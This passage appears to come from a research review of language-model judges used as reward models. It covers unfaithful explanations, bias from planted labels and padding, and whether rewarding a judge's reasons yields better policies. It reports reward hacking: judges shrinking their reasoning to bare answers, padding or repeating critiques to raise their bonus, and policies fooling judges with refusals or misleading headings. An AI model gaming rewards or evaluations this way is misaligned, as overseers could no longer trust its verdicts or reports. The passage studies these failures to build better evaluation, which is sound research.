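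On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but the dates shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't remove their effect. A mention also doesn't prove that a label influenced the verdict. Qwen3-235B referred to labels about the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but these labels shifted its verdicts by only three points.

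These six judges gave their verdicts before their reasons, so the reasons couldn't have affected the verdicts. The results are strong evidence against trusting explanations from judges that answer first, but weaker evidence about judges that reason first. Most of the six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old by 2026.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether the order in which a judge writes its reasons and its verdict matters, using five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their pairs were two paraphrases by the same language model, so neither text deserved to win. They showed the judge false author labels, then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict with a short explanation changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Judging by four named criteria hardly helped, and judges still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. Judges that had to write notes with quotations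 first, then score using only those notes, changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

Named criteria even made the judges easier to sway with padding. Adding redundant text to one summary shifted verdicts toward it by 9 to 14 percentage points when judges used named criteria, 4 to 11 points when they gave direct verdicts, and at most 2 points when their notes were fixed first. Fixing the notes first therefore looks useful, though the results lack confidence intervals. The judge also still chooses which passages to quote, and that choice can be biased.

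### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used response pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judge listed five reasons, and a language model matched them to the human points, using each reason and each point at most once. If $s_{ij}$ is how well human point $i$ matches the judge's reason $j$, from 0 to 1, the score for a pair is

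$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{matchings}} \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij},$$

where $n$ is the number of human points. Suppose people prefer response A in the ibuprofen case because it warns about bleeding, suggests a safer painkiller and gives no dangerous advice. A judge that lists the warning and four remarks about tone scores 1/3.

In one real comparison of two responses, the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3 made three of the four points that people made, including that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini made none of them. It credited the winner for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. A policy could exploit such a judge by adding that heading to ads of any length.

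Across the whole test, the two judges were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched only about half as many human points as the other judge. Even the best of 19 models matched around 40% of the human points. A missing match doesn't prove that a judge relied on something irrelevant, because people leave out some of their reasons too.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. In math, by contrast, correct answers rarely came from invalid solutions.

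The difference arises because a judge choosing between two responses can be right by guessing. If it finds the decisive difference in a share $s$ of pairs and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is $(1+s)/2$, and lucky guesses make up $(1-s)/(1+s)$ of its correct verdicts. At 80% accuracy, $s$ is 0.6 and a quarter of the correct verdicts come from guessing.

Developers can't easily use another model to check a judge's reasons. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed a critique directly, and GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time. When the models instead compared the critique's core arguments with a human critique, Gemini's accuracy rose to 92% and GPT-5-mini's to 86%. However, most preference datasets don't include human explanations to compare against.

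### Do flawed reasons predict a worse policy?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, which had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%). But the judge's reasons didn't match the reference reasons in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of the Reward Reasoning Model's. The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

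A judge's written reasons could therefore reveal a risk of exploitation that its accuracy doesn't. But two judges are too few to establish this, and the better one came from the same model family as the policy, a factor that Malik and colleagues found to matter in PPO.

The reference reasons also have a weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro both compiled them, partly from human reviews, and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Gemini's own verdicts were right, its reasons failed to match only 2% to 6% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Some of that lead probably comes from comparing Gemini with itself.

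### Training on verdicts alone

J1 and RM-R1 reward a judge only for its verdict. If all eight of a judge's attempts at the ibuprofen pair choose A, they get the same reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, whether it cites bleeding or tone. That group therefore does not train the judge to check for bleeding rather than react to tone.

The next table compares judges before reinforcement learning, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on verdicts and reasons. All numbers are percentages. Higher is better for human points matched, and lower is better for right verdicts with unmatched reasons.

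| Judge | Measure | Before | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Human points matched, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Human points matched, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | Right verdicts with unmatched reasons | 10.8 | 22.5 | 4.6 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Right verdicts with unmatched reasons | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
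| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Right verdicts with unmatched reasons | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in four of the five rows. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Chen and colleagues, using RIGHTDIFF, found that verdict-only training raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge. Their reference reasons came from a language model, so the RIGHTDIFF row measures agreement with that model's account of the human preferences.

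A judge can stop writing out its reasoning during training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. The judge earned 3 points for a right prediction, lost 3 for a wrong one, and could gain or lose 1 more for the format. Late in training, its outputs grew very long and its reward dropped. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, and the reward recovered.

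When the researchers penalized outputs shorter than 600 characters, the judge repeated three or four sentences before its answer. First training the judge to imitate example reasoning kept its reasoning coherent, but didn't make it more accurate on the main test. It was right in both orders on 71.4% of pairs, compared with 72.7% for the judge trained without examples and 77.1% for one trained to output only labels. On ideas from other fields, the judge trained on examples scored 48.4%, slightly better than the other two, which scored 46.0% and 45.7%.

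A different training algorithm, also applied after imitation, gradually shortened the reasoning to superficial claims. Some outputs gave being "more recent" as the reason for choosing an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Like RIGHTDIFF's developers, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons. Their score gives more credit when matching reasons come early in the judge's list. With three human points and matches in first and third place, it is

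$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.56.$$

If the matches come second and third, the score falls to 0.39. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus to the reward for a right verdict when its critique is similar enough to the human one. For pairs without a human critique, a second model predicts the bonus, and the researchers keep updating it as the judge changes. Over seven test sets, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

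Judges learned to exploit these rewards too. When Wang, Wang and colleagues scored a critique only by how many human points it covered, the judge wrote too many points and its benchmark accuracy fell. They switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points. In long runs, the judge then repeated identical critiques, which raised its bonus while its verdicts got worse, so they added an instruction to check for repetition. RIGHTDIFF limits how many claims count, which addresses the same problem. Without the limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

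Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Their combined reward removes the incentive to do this, but a judge could still choose a response because it is longer and then list the points that people would list. Its reasons would look better to a human reader without showing any better what drove its verdicts. Running the planted-label test before and after this training would show whether that happens.

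Two studies trained policies with matched judges that differed in whether their training had rewarded the reasons.

| Study | Test of the policy | Judge trained on verdicts only | Judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard-V2, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Comparisons won against the other policy | 39.4% | 52.3% |

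Rewarding the reasons led to better policies in every row, although the confidence intervals overlap for hard prompts. In the first study, the largest gain was in creative writing, even though training barely improved the judge's reasons there. Rewarding the reasons may have helped mostly by preventing the decline that verdict-only training causes.

Language models scored all these tests, and the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments had fooled a judge on the same benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by using four judges. All four preferred the policy trained with the critique bonus, by margins of 5 to 23 points. That policy wrote shorter responses than the other, so padding can't explain its lead. But it trained for only 100 steps, while the refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge took at least 700 steps to become common.

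Chen and colleagues used RIGHTDIFF to label preferences for DPO. The resulting policy scored 56.4 on Arena-Hard and 42.5 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 55.1 and 41.5 for a policy trained with the Skywork scalar model. They didn't include a verdict-only version of RIGHTDIFF in this comparison, so the small lead can't be credited to the reward for reasons.
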